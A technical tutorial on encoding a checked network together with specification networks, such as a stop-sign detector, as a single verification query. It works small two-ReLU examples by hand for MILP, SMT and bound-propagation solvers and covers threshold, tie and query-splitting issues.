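# Encoding a checked network and its specification networks as one verification query

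## What a combined query is and why it is needed

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, in which case testing individual inputs cannot cover it. Before anything can be proved, someone must write the requirement as a formula, which can normally refer only to the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

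Some requirements are easy to write as constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an aircraft collision-avoidance network that takes five measurements as input, including the distance to another aircraft and the relative speeds. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes how to translate this requirement into a range for each of the five measurements and one condition on the output.

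Suppose a network f takes a picture x from a car's front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The car must decelerate as soon as a stop sign comes into view. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this requirement to illustrate the limit of ordinary verification. A formula over pixel values would have to pick out exactly the pictures that contain a stop sign, whatever the sign's position, angle, shape and colour. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, and if someone did, it would already be a stop-sign detector and machine learning would be unnecessary. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

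Xie and colleagues therefore train a second network, g, whose only job is to detect stop signs, and put it inside the requirement:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is a plain condition on the outputs of two networks that take the same picture as input. Here f is the *checked network*, the one whose behaviour the proof is about. The detector g is a *specification network*, which takes the place of a condition in the requirement that is hard to write as formulas. (Xie and colleagues also define a small language, NESAL, for writing such requirements.) A *verification query* is the question of whether any input satisfies every constraint in a list. It is given to a solver, a program that searches for numbers that satisfy the constraints. The constraints describe a violation of the requirement, so any input the solver finds is a *counterexample*.

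### Why the solver receives the negation

The requirement is about all pictures, and no program can run through infinitely many of them. A solver can, however, search for a single picture with given features. An "if ... then" statement fails in only one way, namely when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So the statement

for all x in X: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

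is true exactly when the following search comes up empty:

find an x in X with g(x) = "yes" and f(x) ≠ "decelerate".

X is the set of admissible inputs, for instance all pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Solvers report "satisfiable", or SAT, when such an x exists, and "unsatisfiable", or UNSAT, when none does. UNSAT proves the requirement. (The main theorem in Xie and colleagues has these the wrong way round in print: it calls the property true when the negated condition is satisfiable, which contradicts the construction around it.)

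Negating the requirement is simple and easy to forget. VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries about neural networks, accepts only questions of the form "is there an input such that ...", so users must negate their "for all" requirements by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues list this among the language's weaknesses. The organisers of the field's annual contest also read each specification as the definition of a counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). An engineer who submits the stop-sign requirement without negating it will get SAT as soon as the solver finds one picture on which the car behaves well, and may mistake that picture for a failure.

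Negation also changes how the constraints are joined. A classifier usually outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. "f decelerates" means that the score for "decelerate" is higher than the other three, which is three inequalities joined by "and". "f does not decelerate" means that at least one of the other scores is as high or higher, which is three inequalities joined by "or". Solvers can handle an "and" with little computation, but they have to consider separate cases for an "or".

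### Two graphs over one input

A solver needs the networks written as constraints. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define a network as a computational graph. Each node has a small computation attached, and arrows carry results between nodes without forming loops. Running the network on a picture means computing the nodes in the order the arrows give. To turn the graph into constraints, Xie and colleagues give every neuron a variable and write one equation that ties it to the variables feeding into it. The equations all hold only when every variable has the value the real network would compute.

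Most of each equation is a weighted sum, which is linear and easy to handle. The difficulty lies in the activation function that follows. The usual choice in verification is ReLU, which returns max(0, z): zero when the sum z is negative, and z itself otherwise. As a constraint on the output y, it reads

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Each side of the "or" is linear, so choosing one side for every ReLU turns the whole network into a system of linear equations and inequalities.

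A *product query* puts two or more such graphs into one problem. For the stop sign it contains these constraints:

- every pixel of x lies between 0 and 1;
- the equations of f hold, starting from x;
- the equations of g hold, starting from the same x;
- g's score for "yes" is at least its score for "no";
- at least one of f's scores for "left", "right" and "accelerate" is at least its score for "decelerate".

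(Ties count as violations here. That is the cautious choice, though a counterexample that turns out to be an exact tie deserves a second look.)

The variables of x are the *shared input* of f and g. Without a shared input the query would be useless, because the solver could assign an image of a stop sign to g and an image of an empty road to f, then report a violation that can never happen. The two graphs need to be connected only at this input and through the final constraints on the scores. Xie and colleagues remark that it makes no logical difference how many networks a formula contains or which of them belong to the specification.

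Bollig's lecture notes give the theory behind that remark. They define a logic that combines linear arithmetic with statements of the form "network N maps x to y", and a formula may name several networks. If all of them use only ReLU, an algorithm translates the formula into ordinary linear arithmetic over the real numbers, in time polynomial in the formula's size. That arithmetic is decidable, which means that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. One example in the notes is a property of two networks, namely that two classifiers agree on every input from a given set. If it holds, a small classifier can safely replace a large one on those inputs.

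A decidable query can still be slow to solve. A product query is roughly as large as its networks combined, but the numbers of possible cases multiply. A controller with thirty ReLUs has up to 2^30 combinations of sides, about a billion. Adding a detector with thirty more raises the maximum to 2^60, about a billion billion.

### Three kinds of solver

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. A sound but incomplete verifier never certifies a network that violates the property, but it sometimes returns "unknown" for one that satisfies it. Boetius and Leue instead use *complete* to mean that the verifier always terminates.

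Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a 0-or-1 variable that records which side of zero its input sum falls on. The solver either returns values for all the variables, which include the offending picture, or reports that no such values exist. In exact arithmetic the method is sound and complete. Real MILP solvers round their numbers, and Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which this rounding led a verifier to a wrong proof.

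A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula that combines arithmetic statements using "and", "or" and "not". The ReLU constraint above can be included almost unchanged. The solver tries one side of each "or", checks whether the remaining arithmetic statements are consistent, and backtracks if they are not. It returns SAT with a satisfying assignment, or UNSAT if none exists. Z3 is a general SMT solver, while Marabou is built for neural networks. For ReLU networks, these methods too are sound and complete in principle, given enough time.

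Bound propagation takes in the graph and a range for every input, then computes lower and upper limits on each node's value, node by node. If the final limits rule out a violation, the property is proved. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the limits may be too wide. The method is therefore sound and incomplete. It also takes little computation. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), it needs a fixed number of passes over the network, while the worst-case computation for complete methods doubles with every ReLU that the bounds don't show to be always active or always inactive.

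Bounding each network's output separately can be too imprecise to verify a product query. Suppose a detector and a controller share a single input x between 0 and 1. The detector outputs "yes" when x − 0.5 ≥ 0, and the controller brakes when x − 0.3 > 0. The requirement that the controller brake whenever the detector outputs "yes" holds, since every x of at least 0.5 is above 0.3. But the detector's value ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and the controller's from −0.3 to 0.7. Taken separately, these ranges allow a "yes" together with a failure to brake, because they omit the fact that both values come from the same x.

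Splitting the input range at x = 0.4 fixes this. For x up to 0.4, the detector's value is at most −0.1, so it never outputs "yes". For x from 0.4 upwards, the controller's value is at least 0.1, so it always brakes. This proves the property on both halves, and therefore on the whole range. The method is called branch and bound. It splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again where the bounds fail. It makes bound propagation complete and is the dominant approach in current practice. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors, accepts general computation graphs, and still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. Another remedy is to use bounds that record which values have a common source. PyRAT came third, and its team credits such bounds for the tool's handling of queries that relate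 several inputs and networks.

### What a proof covers

If the solver returns UNSAT, then f decelerates on every picture in X for which g outputs "yes", but this doesn't prove that the car brakes for stop signs. If g misses signs half hidden by leaves, f may do anything on those pictures. If g never outputs "yes" on X, every controller meets the requirement. A separate query for some x in X with g(x) = "yes" would detect this last case, but not g's failure on partly hidden signs.

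False alarms from g distort the result in the other direction. If some pattern of noise makes g output "yes", f must brake for that noise too, and if it doesn't, the solver may return the noise as a counterexample. Somebody then has to look at the picture and decide which network is wrong.

The guarantee is only as good as the specification network, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats as the obvious limitation of the approach. If both networks miss the same sign, the proof still succeeds and the car drives past it. Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data from the checked network, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could publish reference detectors. Different training data makes shared errors less likely, but it does not measure how often the detector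 is wrong. Measuring that requires ordinary testing, so the case for the car's safety depends on both the proof and test statistics.

A smaller gap affects all neural network verification. Solvers mostly reason about real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such differences, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs here, because anyone can run both networks on the picture and check the outputs. The competition's organisers do this with every counterexample a tool submits.

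### Where encodings differ

Published encodings of product queries differ mainly in three design choices. One is how to relate the networks' inputs. In the stop-sign example, both networks read the same pixels, so the query only needs to set the two input vectors equal. Often the detector takes a smaller picture than the controller, or differently scaled numbers, and the query must also encode the conversion. A specification network can also feed into the checked network instead of running beside it. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), a generative network describes the set of pictures on which a classifier must stay correct, so the solver searches over the generator's inputs and the pictures become intermediate values.

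The engineer also has to choose where to put the property's "if ... then" logic. It can stay outside the networks, as a formula over their outputs, which suits SMT. Or it can be built into extra layers that compute a single number, non-negative exactly when the property holds on the given input. Boetius and Leue call this a satisfaction function, and it suits bound propagation, which works best with one number to bound. Sometimes the query language can't express the property, so part of it has to go into the network. For example, one competition benchmark checks a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid, and the physical constraints involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB could not express these, so the benchmark's designers built the calculation of the violations into the network.

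The remaining choice is whether to merge the networks into one file. ONNX, the standard file format, stores a network as a graph of operations, so two graphs with a common input can be joined into one. Merging was the usual workaround for years because the first version of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not what runs in the car, and that merging keeps a solver from reusing bounds when the same network appears twice. Their new version of the language lets a query declare several networks separately. The solver must then join them itself, and in the 2026 competition some tools still fell back on the old format when they encountered constructs they did not support.

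## A two-input controller and detector encoded by hand for three kinds of solver

Two networks with one ReLU each are small enough to encode and solve on paper. Their shared input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. The checked network is a controller that computes a brake score,

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5),

and the specification network is a detector that computes a detection score,

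g = ReLU(x1 − 0.5).

The property to prove is: if g ≥ 0.2, then f ≥ 0.2.

The property holds. If g ≥ 0.2, the detector's ReLU has a positive output, which equals its input, so x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0.2 and x1 ≥ 0.7. Since x2 is never negative, x1 + x2 − 0.5 is also at least 0.2, and so is f. There is no margin at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0, where both scores equal exactly 0.2, and this point causes most of the problems described below.

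A violation would be an input with g ≥ 0.2 and f < 0.2.

### Linking the inputs

If an engineer gives each network its own input variables, (u1, u2) for the controller and (v1, v2) for the detector, and forgets to link them, the solver can assign u = (0, 0), which makes f = 0, and v = (1, 0), which makes g = 0.5. These values satisfy every constraint, so the solver returns SAT. The counterexample is false because no single input produces both scores. At (0, 0) the detector score g is 0, and at (1, 0) the brake score f is 0.5.

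Adding the equations u1 = v1 and u2 = v2 fixes the query. Xie and colleagues write this link as a precondition of the property. It adds almost no work for the solver, because Marabou's preprocessor merges any variables it finds to be equal (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). The constraints below achieve the same effect by using x1 and x2 in both networks from the start. The detector ignores x2, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

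The link between the two networks' inputs can also be looser than an equation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the SMT solver from which Marabou descends. One of its queries puts two copies of a network side by side on inputs that may differ by a small amount δ in each coordinate. In the example, if the controller's input may differ from the detector's by up to 0.05, the controller may receive 0.65 when the detector receives x1 = 0.7, so f can drop to 0.15 and the property fails. Katz and colleagues could solve their two-copy queries only for small networks. They attribute this to the doubled number of ReLUs and to inputs that range over the whole domain instead of a small region, and a product query over all possible inputs has both problems.

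### The mixed-integer program

The usual way to write a ReLU for a MILP solver is the *big-M* encoding, in which a 0-or-1 variable switches linear constraints on and off with the help of a large constant. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a version with separate constants for the two sides. If z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

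- y ≥ z and y ≥ 0;
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a);
- y ≤ u·a;
- a is 0 or 1.

With a = 1, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z force y = z, and the limit y ≤ u excludes nothing. With a = 0, the last limit forces y = 0, which is possible only if z ≤ 0.

In the example, x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and x1 − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Using a for the controller and b for the detector, the whole program is:

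- minimise f, subject to
- f ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5 and f ≥ 0;
- f ≤ x1 + x2 − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − a) and f ≤ 1.5a;
- g ≥ x1 − 0.5 and g ≥ 0;
- g ≤ x1 − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − b) and g ≤ 0.5b;
- g ≥ 0.2;
- x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and a and b are each 0 or 1.

The property holds if the minimum is at least 0.2. Minimising f avoids the strict inequality f < 0.2, which MILP solvers don't accept, and gives the margin by which the property holds or fails.

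The solver begins with a *relaxation*, in which a and b may take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve, and its minimum can't be higher than the true one. Here the relaxation gives 0, at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0, with a = 0 and b = 0.4. All the constraints hold there with g = 0.2, although the real detector outputs 0 at x1 = 0.4. The cause is the fractional b. Adding the two upper limits on g gives 2g ≤ x1, so the relaxation allows any g up to half of x1. (Tjeng and colleagues point out that relaxing the 0-or-1 variable yields a convex approximation of the ReLU already known from earlier work. On a graph it is a triangle around the ReLU's bent line.)

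Since 0 is below 0.2, the solver branches on b. If b = 0, then g ≤ 0, which contradicts g ≥ 0.2. If b = 1, then g = x1 − 0.5, so x1 ≥ 0.7 and f is at least 0.2. The point (0.7, 0) attains that value with a = 1, so the exact minimum is 0.2 and the property is true. The solver never has to branch on a. It could also have avoided branching on b, because g ≤ 0.5b and g ≥ 0.2 require b ≥ 0.4, and b is binary, so it must be 1.

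Several of the MILP verifiers that preceded Tjeng and colleagues used a single constant M instead of separate constants l and u. With M = 1.5 for both ReLUs in the example, the relaxation allows a detector score of 0.5 at x1 = 0, so the search starts from an even looser approximation of the real detector. The final answer is still correct, but a constant that is too small can make it wrong. With u = 0.3 for the detector, the constraints g ≥ x1 − 0.5 and g ≤ 0.3b exclude every input with x1 above 0.8. The solver would miss any violation in that region and could wrongly report a proof.

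Tjeng and colleagues measured how much tight bounds speed up solving. They checked a classifier of handwritten digits on all images close to a given one. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only the nearby ones, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds and the average number of cases searched from about 2 to about 650.

A product query over the whole input domain has no such neighbourhood. Only the detector's condition narrows the inputs, and it helps only if the solver propagates it back to them. In the example, g ≥ 0.2 gives x1 ≥ 0.7, so the controller's sum lies between 0.2 and 1.5. Both ReLUs are then always active and no 0-or-1 variable remains. Some tools do work backwards in this way. Wu and colleagues list a forward-backward analysis among Marabou's seven ways of computing bounds, and CORA, which came sixth in the 2026 competition, repeatedly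 tightens its enclosure of the unsafe inputs.

### The SMT query

An SMT solver takes the violation as it stands. With p and q for the sums before the ReLUs, the query is:

- x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1;
- p = x1 + x2 − 0.5 and f = ReLU(p);
- q = x1 − 0.5 and g = ReLU(q);
- g ≥ 0.2 and f < 0.2.

A general SMT solver needs each ReLU written as an "or" of its active side (y = z) and its inactive side (y = 0), so two ReLUs give four combinations. An inactive detector has g = 0, which rules out two of them. If the detector is active, x1 is at least 0.7, but x1 + x2 is at most 0.5 when the controller is inactive and less than 0.7 when it is active. Either way x2 would have to be negative, so all four combinations fail and the solver returns UNSAT.

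One split is enough if the solver keeps a little more information about ReLUs that it hasn't split yet. Marabou's preprocessor adds linear constraints that hold on both sides of the "or". For the controller these include f ≥ p. Splitting on the detector's ReLU then settles the query:

- inactive: g = 0, which contradicts g ≥ 0.2;
- active: g = x1 − 0.5, so f ≥ p = g + x2 ≥ 0.2, which contradicts f < 0.2.

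The controller's ReLU stays unsplit in both cases.

In the active case, adding f − x1 − x2 ≥ −0.5, x1 − g ≥ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0 and g ≥ 0.2 gives f ≥ 0.2. Marabou can record such sums as a certificate, a tree with one branch for each split and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. A separate checker can then confirm the UNSAT answer with simple arithmetic. In 2024, certificate recording worked with only some of Marabou's features and did not work with parallel solving.

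Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to put off splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear constraints, by treating the input and output of a ReLU as two variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. In the example, it might begin with x1 = x2 = 0, q = −0.5 and g = 0.2. The linear constraints hold, but g isn't ReLU(q). Reluplex can repair this by raising q to 0.2, which pushes x1 to 0.7 and p to 0.2. Now f has to rise to 0.2 as well, but that exceeds its upper limit. Such repairs are good at finding counterexamples, but on their own they never prove that none exists. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU after repairing it too many times (five in the published experiments).

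It also fixes a ReLU as active, without splitting, when the lower bound on the ReLU's output is above zero. The query already contains g ≥ 0.2, so with this rule the example needs no split. The rule helps less with a larger detector, because the detector's verdict usually comes from comparing two weighted sums, which doesn't directly fix any ReLU.

On real networks, the shortcut still removes many cases. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, and often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others. They also gave eight simple satisfiable queries to general solvers, with a four-hour limit. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the MILP solver Gurobi solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight. Tjeng and colleagues later found their MILP verifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex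 at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier, so the Reluplex results don't make SMT the better approach.

The distinction between the two has since become less clear. Marabou has replaced the Reluplex procedure with one that minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints, and it can also pass the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP. Its developers report that the two routes tend to do well on different problems. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, keeps the architecture of an SMT solver but uses bounds on the network to rule out cases. Vibecheck, which came second, combines bound propagation, MILP solving and branch and bound. Its team had the AI assistant Claude Code write it over two months.

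### Bound propagation

For bound propagation, the implication has to become a single output. It is true when its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true. The number 0.2 − g is positive when the detector score is below the threshold, and f − 0.2 is non-negative when the brake score is high enough. An "or" needs only one of them, so the output takes the larger:

s = max(0.2 − g, f − 0.2).

If s ≥ 0 on every input, the property holds, apart from a subtlety about g = 0.2 covered in the next subsection. Here s is a satisfaction function for a single implication; longer formulas need nested maxima and minima.

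Plain interval bounds put g between 0 and 0.5 and f between 0 and 1.5. So 0.2 − g lies between −0.3 and 0.2, and f − 0.2 lies between −0.2 and 1.3. The larger of the two is at least −0.2. The true minimum of s is 0, but the interval bound is negative, so the tool has to return "unknown".

Splitting the input at x1 = 0.7 gives two cases. When x1 ≤ 0.7, g is at most 0.2, so 0.2 − g ≥ 0. When x1 ≥ 0.7, f is at least 0.2, so f − 0.2 ≥ 0. Hence s ≥ 0 in both cases.

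A person can see that 0.7 is the right place to cut, but a program that always halves the range of x1 cuts at 0.5, then 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on. Because 0.7 has no finite binary expansion, the program never cuts there. One interval always contains 0.7 in its interior, where the lower bound on s is slightly negative, so in exact arithmetic the program runs forever even though the property is true. If the requirement on the controller drops from f ≥ 0.2 to f ≥ 0.19, seven cuts are enough. Input splitting with interval bounds is guaranteed to finish only when the property holds with some margin.

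The way s is written matters too. Boetius and Leue show how to build a maximum from a ReLU: max(A, B) = ReLU(A − B) + B. With A = 0.2 − g and B = f − 0.2, this gives

s = ReLU(0.4 − g − f) + f − 0.2.

This form computes the same function but has different interval bounds. For x1 up to 0.7, the ReLU term is at least 0 and f − 0.2 is at least −0.2, so the lower bound on s is −0.2 and the proof for the left half fails. This happens because plain interval arithmetic doesn't account for f appearing in both terms. If A and B are swapped, the proof succeeds for the left half but fails for the right. Boetius and Leue also allow a max-pooling layer, which takes the maximum directly and works better here with plain intervals.

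Stronger tools replace the fixed ranges with linear expressions in the inputs. The ReLU's output is always at least its input, so f ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5. For the detector, the triangle from the MILP relaxation gives g ≤ x1/2. With these bounds, the best possible lower bound on s is −0.1, at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0. This is tighter than −0.2 but still does not prove the property. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, uses bounds of this type without splitting, so it could not prove the property.

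One split on the detector's ReLU is enough for linear bounds. If the ReLU is inactive, g = 0 and s is at least 0.2. If it is active, g = x1 − 0.5. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so

s ≥ (f − g)/2 ≥ ((x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − 0.5))/2 = x2/2 ≥ 0.

The x1 in the controller's bound cancels the x1 in the detector's. Plain intervals can't cancel these terms, and their bound in the active case stays at −0.2 even after the same ReLU split.

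Current tools choose between the two kinds of splitting mostly by size. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the teams' own descriptions for 2026. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones. α,β-CROWN uses each ReLU split as an extra constraint when it computes linear bounds. Agate is the closest to the method worked by hand here. It turns the network and the property into a single model, then applies interval bounds and input splitting. It came last, which its team attributes partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Marabou can divide a query among several processors, and by default it divides the input ranges only when there are at most ten inputs. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and cutting each pixel's range once would produce more cases than any computer could check.

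### Thresholds hit exactly

The original property and the condition s ≥ 0 differ only when g = 0.2 and f < 0.2. Such an input violates the property, because the detector has reached its threshold and the controller hasn't. But 0.2 − g = 0, so s = 0 and the input passes. The condition s ≥ 0 therefore encodes "if g > 0.2, then f ≥ 0.2".

No input of this kind exists in the example, because g = 0.2 means x1 = 0.7, which makes f at least 0.2. It is tempting to conclude that the difference never matters. But take a detector whose score stops rising at 0.2:

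h = 0.2 − ReLU(0.2 − g).

Here h is the smaller of g and 0.2, and it reaches 0.2 exactly when g does, so "if h ≥ 0.2, then f ≥ 0.2" is the same requirement as before. But 0.2 − h is never negative, so the output s is non-negative for every controller, including one that never brakes, and proving this shows nothing about the controller. The same problem can occur whenever a threshold is set at the top of a score's range.

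Slightly lowering the threshold inside s closes the gap but can produce false alarms. For the original detector, with 0.19 instead of 0.2, the input (0.695, 0) gives g = f = 0.195 and s = −0.005. Running the two networks on this input shows that it doesn't violate the original property.

MILP solvers have the same difficulty with the constraint f < 0.2. An engineer who wants a yes-or-no query instead of a minimum might write f ≤ 0.2. The solver then returns (0.7, 0), where both scores are 0.2, as a violation, even though the property holds. Writing f ≤ 0.199 makes the query unsatisfiable, but this proves only that f stays above 0.199 when the detector fires. Relaxing "<" to "≤" is the safer error because it enlarges the set of violations, so an UNSAT result still proves the property, and a person can check any counterexample.

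SMT solvers can handle strict inequalities exactly. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) leaves them out of its simplex-based solver and refers to a 2006 method by Dutertre and de Moura. The method replaces f < 0.2 with f ≤ 0.2 − δ, where δ is an infinitely small positive quantity kept symbolic throughout the arithmetic. The textbook adds that most neural network properties don't need strict inequalities. This is plausible for trained networks, whose scores rarely equal a threshold exactly, but a saturated output can equal one across a whole region of inputs.

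Other tools rewrite "<" as "≤". *DNNV* (2021), which describes a framework for translating properties between verifiers, contains a proof that this is possible. It works on a computer's rounded numbers because f < 0.2 is the same as f being at most the next number below 0.2 that the format can store. The real numbers have no such next number, so in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, as Roy and colleagues define it, the meaning of a comparison depends on the number type that the query declares.

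The framework also turns a violation into two extra layers. They compute by how much the input misses each of the violation's conditions and add up the shortfalls. In the example the sum is

r = ReLU(0.2 − g) + ReLU(f − 0.2).

It is zero exactly when g ≥ 0.2 and f ≤ 0.2. It is therefore zero at (0.7, 0), an input that the output s passes. Without the rewriting of "<", a verifier would report a violation there, so two reasonable encodings of one implication can give opposite answers.

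Rounding makes such cases harder to judge. Reluplex computes with rounded numbers, checks its accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and starts from fresh coefficients if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this check does not guarantee soundness, and in the example any error is larger than the margin.

The competition's organisers changed their rules for this reason in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make a query with no solution as written satisfiable, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the outputs satisfy theirs only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. The point (0.7,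 0) would be such a counterexample. Agate's parser didn't accept strict inequalities at the time of the contest.

Xie and colleagues write the active side of the ReLU constraint with a strict inequality, z > 0. Replacing it with z ≥ 0 changes nothing, because the active and inactive sides both give an output of 0 at z = 0.

### From one implication to several queries

The example's property has one condition on each side of the "if ... then", so its violation is a plain list of constraints joined by "and". Other requirements contain an "or" once negated, and then the engineer has to submit several queries or use a solver that accepts an "or". With A, B, C and D standing for single inequalities on the outputs, the basic cases are these:

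| Requirement | Violation | Queries without "or" |
|---|---|---|
| If A and B, then C | A, B and not C | 1 |
| If A or B, then C | A and not C, or B and not C | 2 |
| If A, then C or D | A, not C and not D | 1 |
| If A, then C and D | A and not C, or A and not D | 2 |

An "or" before "then" and an "and" after it each split the property into more queries, and the two counts multiply. The property is proved only if every query returns UNSAT, and a single SAT result refutes it.

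An "if and only if" property consists of two implications joined by "and", so it takes two queries. In the example, the second implication, "if f ≥ 0.2, then g ≥ 0.2", is false because at (0, 1) the brake score f is 0.5 and the detector score g is 0.

For a classifier with m classes, an *argmax* verdict, in which the class with the highest score wins, is an "and" of m − 1 comparisons. When the verdict comes before "then", it goes into the query unchanged and adds no queries. When it comes after "then", its negation is an "or" that requires m − 1 queries. For example, suppose a car must decelerate if one detector reports a stop sign or another reports a red light, and the controller chooses among four commands. The two alternatives before "then" and the three competing commands after it require 2 × 3 = 6 queries.

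The ACAS Xu properties in Katz and colleagues' study include several of these patterns, except that the best of the five advisories has the lowest score. One property forbids "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead. The network violates it if that advisory has the lowest score, which takes one query with four inequalities. Another property requires "strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The network violates it if any of the other four advisories scores lower than "strong right", which takes four queries. A third property allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". The network violates it if one of the other three advisories scores lower than both, which takes three queries with two inequalities each. Reluplex found a counterexample to this third property, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

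Some properties compare two verdicts, for example "both networks choose the same class". The networks violate this property when they choose different classes, and with ten classes there are 90 such pairs.

Solvers offer ways to avoid the long lists. Tjeng and colleagues put all the competing classes into one MILP, with a new variable for the highest competing score. Each competitor gets a 0-or-1 variable, exactly one of which must be 1, and the chosen competitor's score becomes the maximum. Before solving, they discard every class whose upper bound is no higher than the best lower bound among the competitors, since it can't raise the maximum. An SMT solver accepts the "or" directly. With bound propagation, the condition after "then" becomes the smallest of the m − 1 differences between c's score and the others. The competition's format allows an "or" of "and"s for both inputs and outputs,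 and robustness queries for classifiers use it to list the wrong classes. One combined query avoids recomputing the same bounds, while separate queries can run in parallel, each with tighter constraints.

Here too, the encoding must specify how to treat ties. Tjeng and colleagues define a classifier as robust if the correct class scores higher than every other class, but their query searches for an input on which the correct class scores strictly lower than the best competitor. An input with an exact tie therefore violates the definition without satisfying the query. Using "≤" instead of "<" in the query would match the definition.

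Classifiers often convert their scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which uses exponentials and so can't be written as linear constraints. With two classes, a threshold on a probability can still be written as a single linear inequality on the scores. For example, the probability of "yes" is at least 0.9 exactly when the "yes" score exceeds the "no" score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. With three or more classes, no single linear inequality is equivalent, so the engineer has to choose a threshold on the scores themselves or use a verifier that can bound the softmax.

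## Traffic-sign and digit classifiers checked against detectors and autoencoders

Xie and colleagues introduced the term "specification network" and built the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier (NSV), a tool for proving properties that contain such networks. They tried it on small classifiers for two public image collections. MNIST has 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has about 52,000 pictures of road signs in 43 classes. The encoding is the SMT query from the previous section, with 20 to 210 ReLUs instead of two.

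### From a NESAL property to a query

A property in NESAL has three parts, in a notation borrowed from Hoare logic, a 1969 system for reasoning about programs. For the stop sign they are:

- precondition: x1 = x2;
- assignments: y1 is the output of f on x1, and y2 is the output of g on x2;
- postcondition: if y2 = "yes", then y1 = "decelerate".

The property holds if the postcondition is true whenever the inputs meet the precondition and y1 and y2 are the networks' outputs. The precondition here only links the inputs. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues instead write the same x in both assignments.

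A query may use the same network twice. To state that small changes to a picture never change f's classification, it limits the distance between two pictures in the precondition, runs f on both in the assignments, and requires equal outputs in the postcondition. The precondition can't refer to outputs, so if an image generator's output is a classifier's input, the equation between them has to go on the "if" side of an implication in the postcondition.

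In the translation, every neuron again has its own variable and constraints. Joining those of f with "and" gives one formula, N(f), and those of g give N(g). The whole property becomes

if precondition and N(f) and N(g), then postcondition,

and its negation, which goes to the solver, is

precondition and N(f) and N(g) and not postcondition.

Negating an "if ... then" statement keeps its "if" part and negates only its "then" part, which here is the postcondition. The networks are in the "if" part, so the query never requires y ≠ ReLU(z). Specialised solvers such as Marabou cannot express that requirement, because they treat the ReLU as a built-in constraint and accept only y = ReLU(z). Planet, Reluplex and Marabou can therefore all take the query, provided that they support every type of network in it. General SMT solvers could handle either constraint, since they treat a ReLU as an ordinary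 formula.

The misprint mentioned earlier is in the theorem about this negated formula, which must be *unsatisfiable* for the property to hold.

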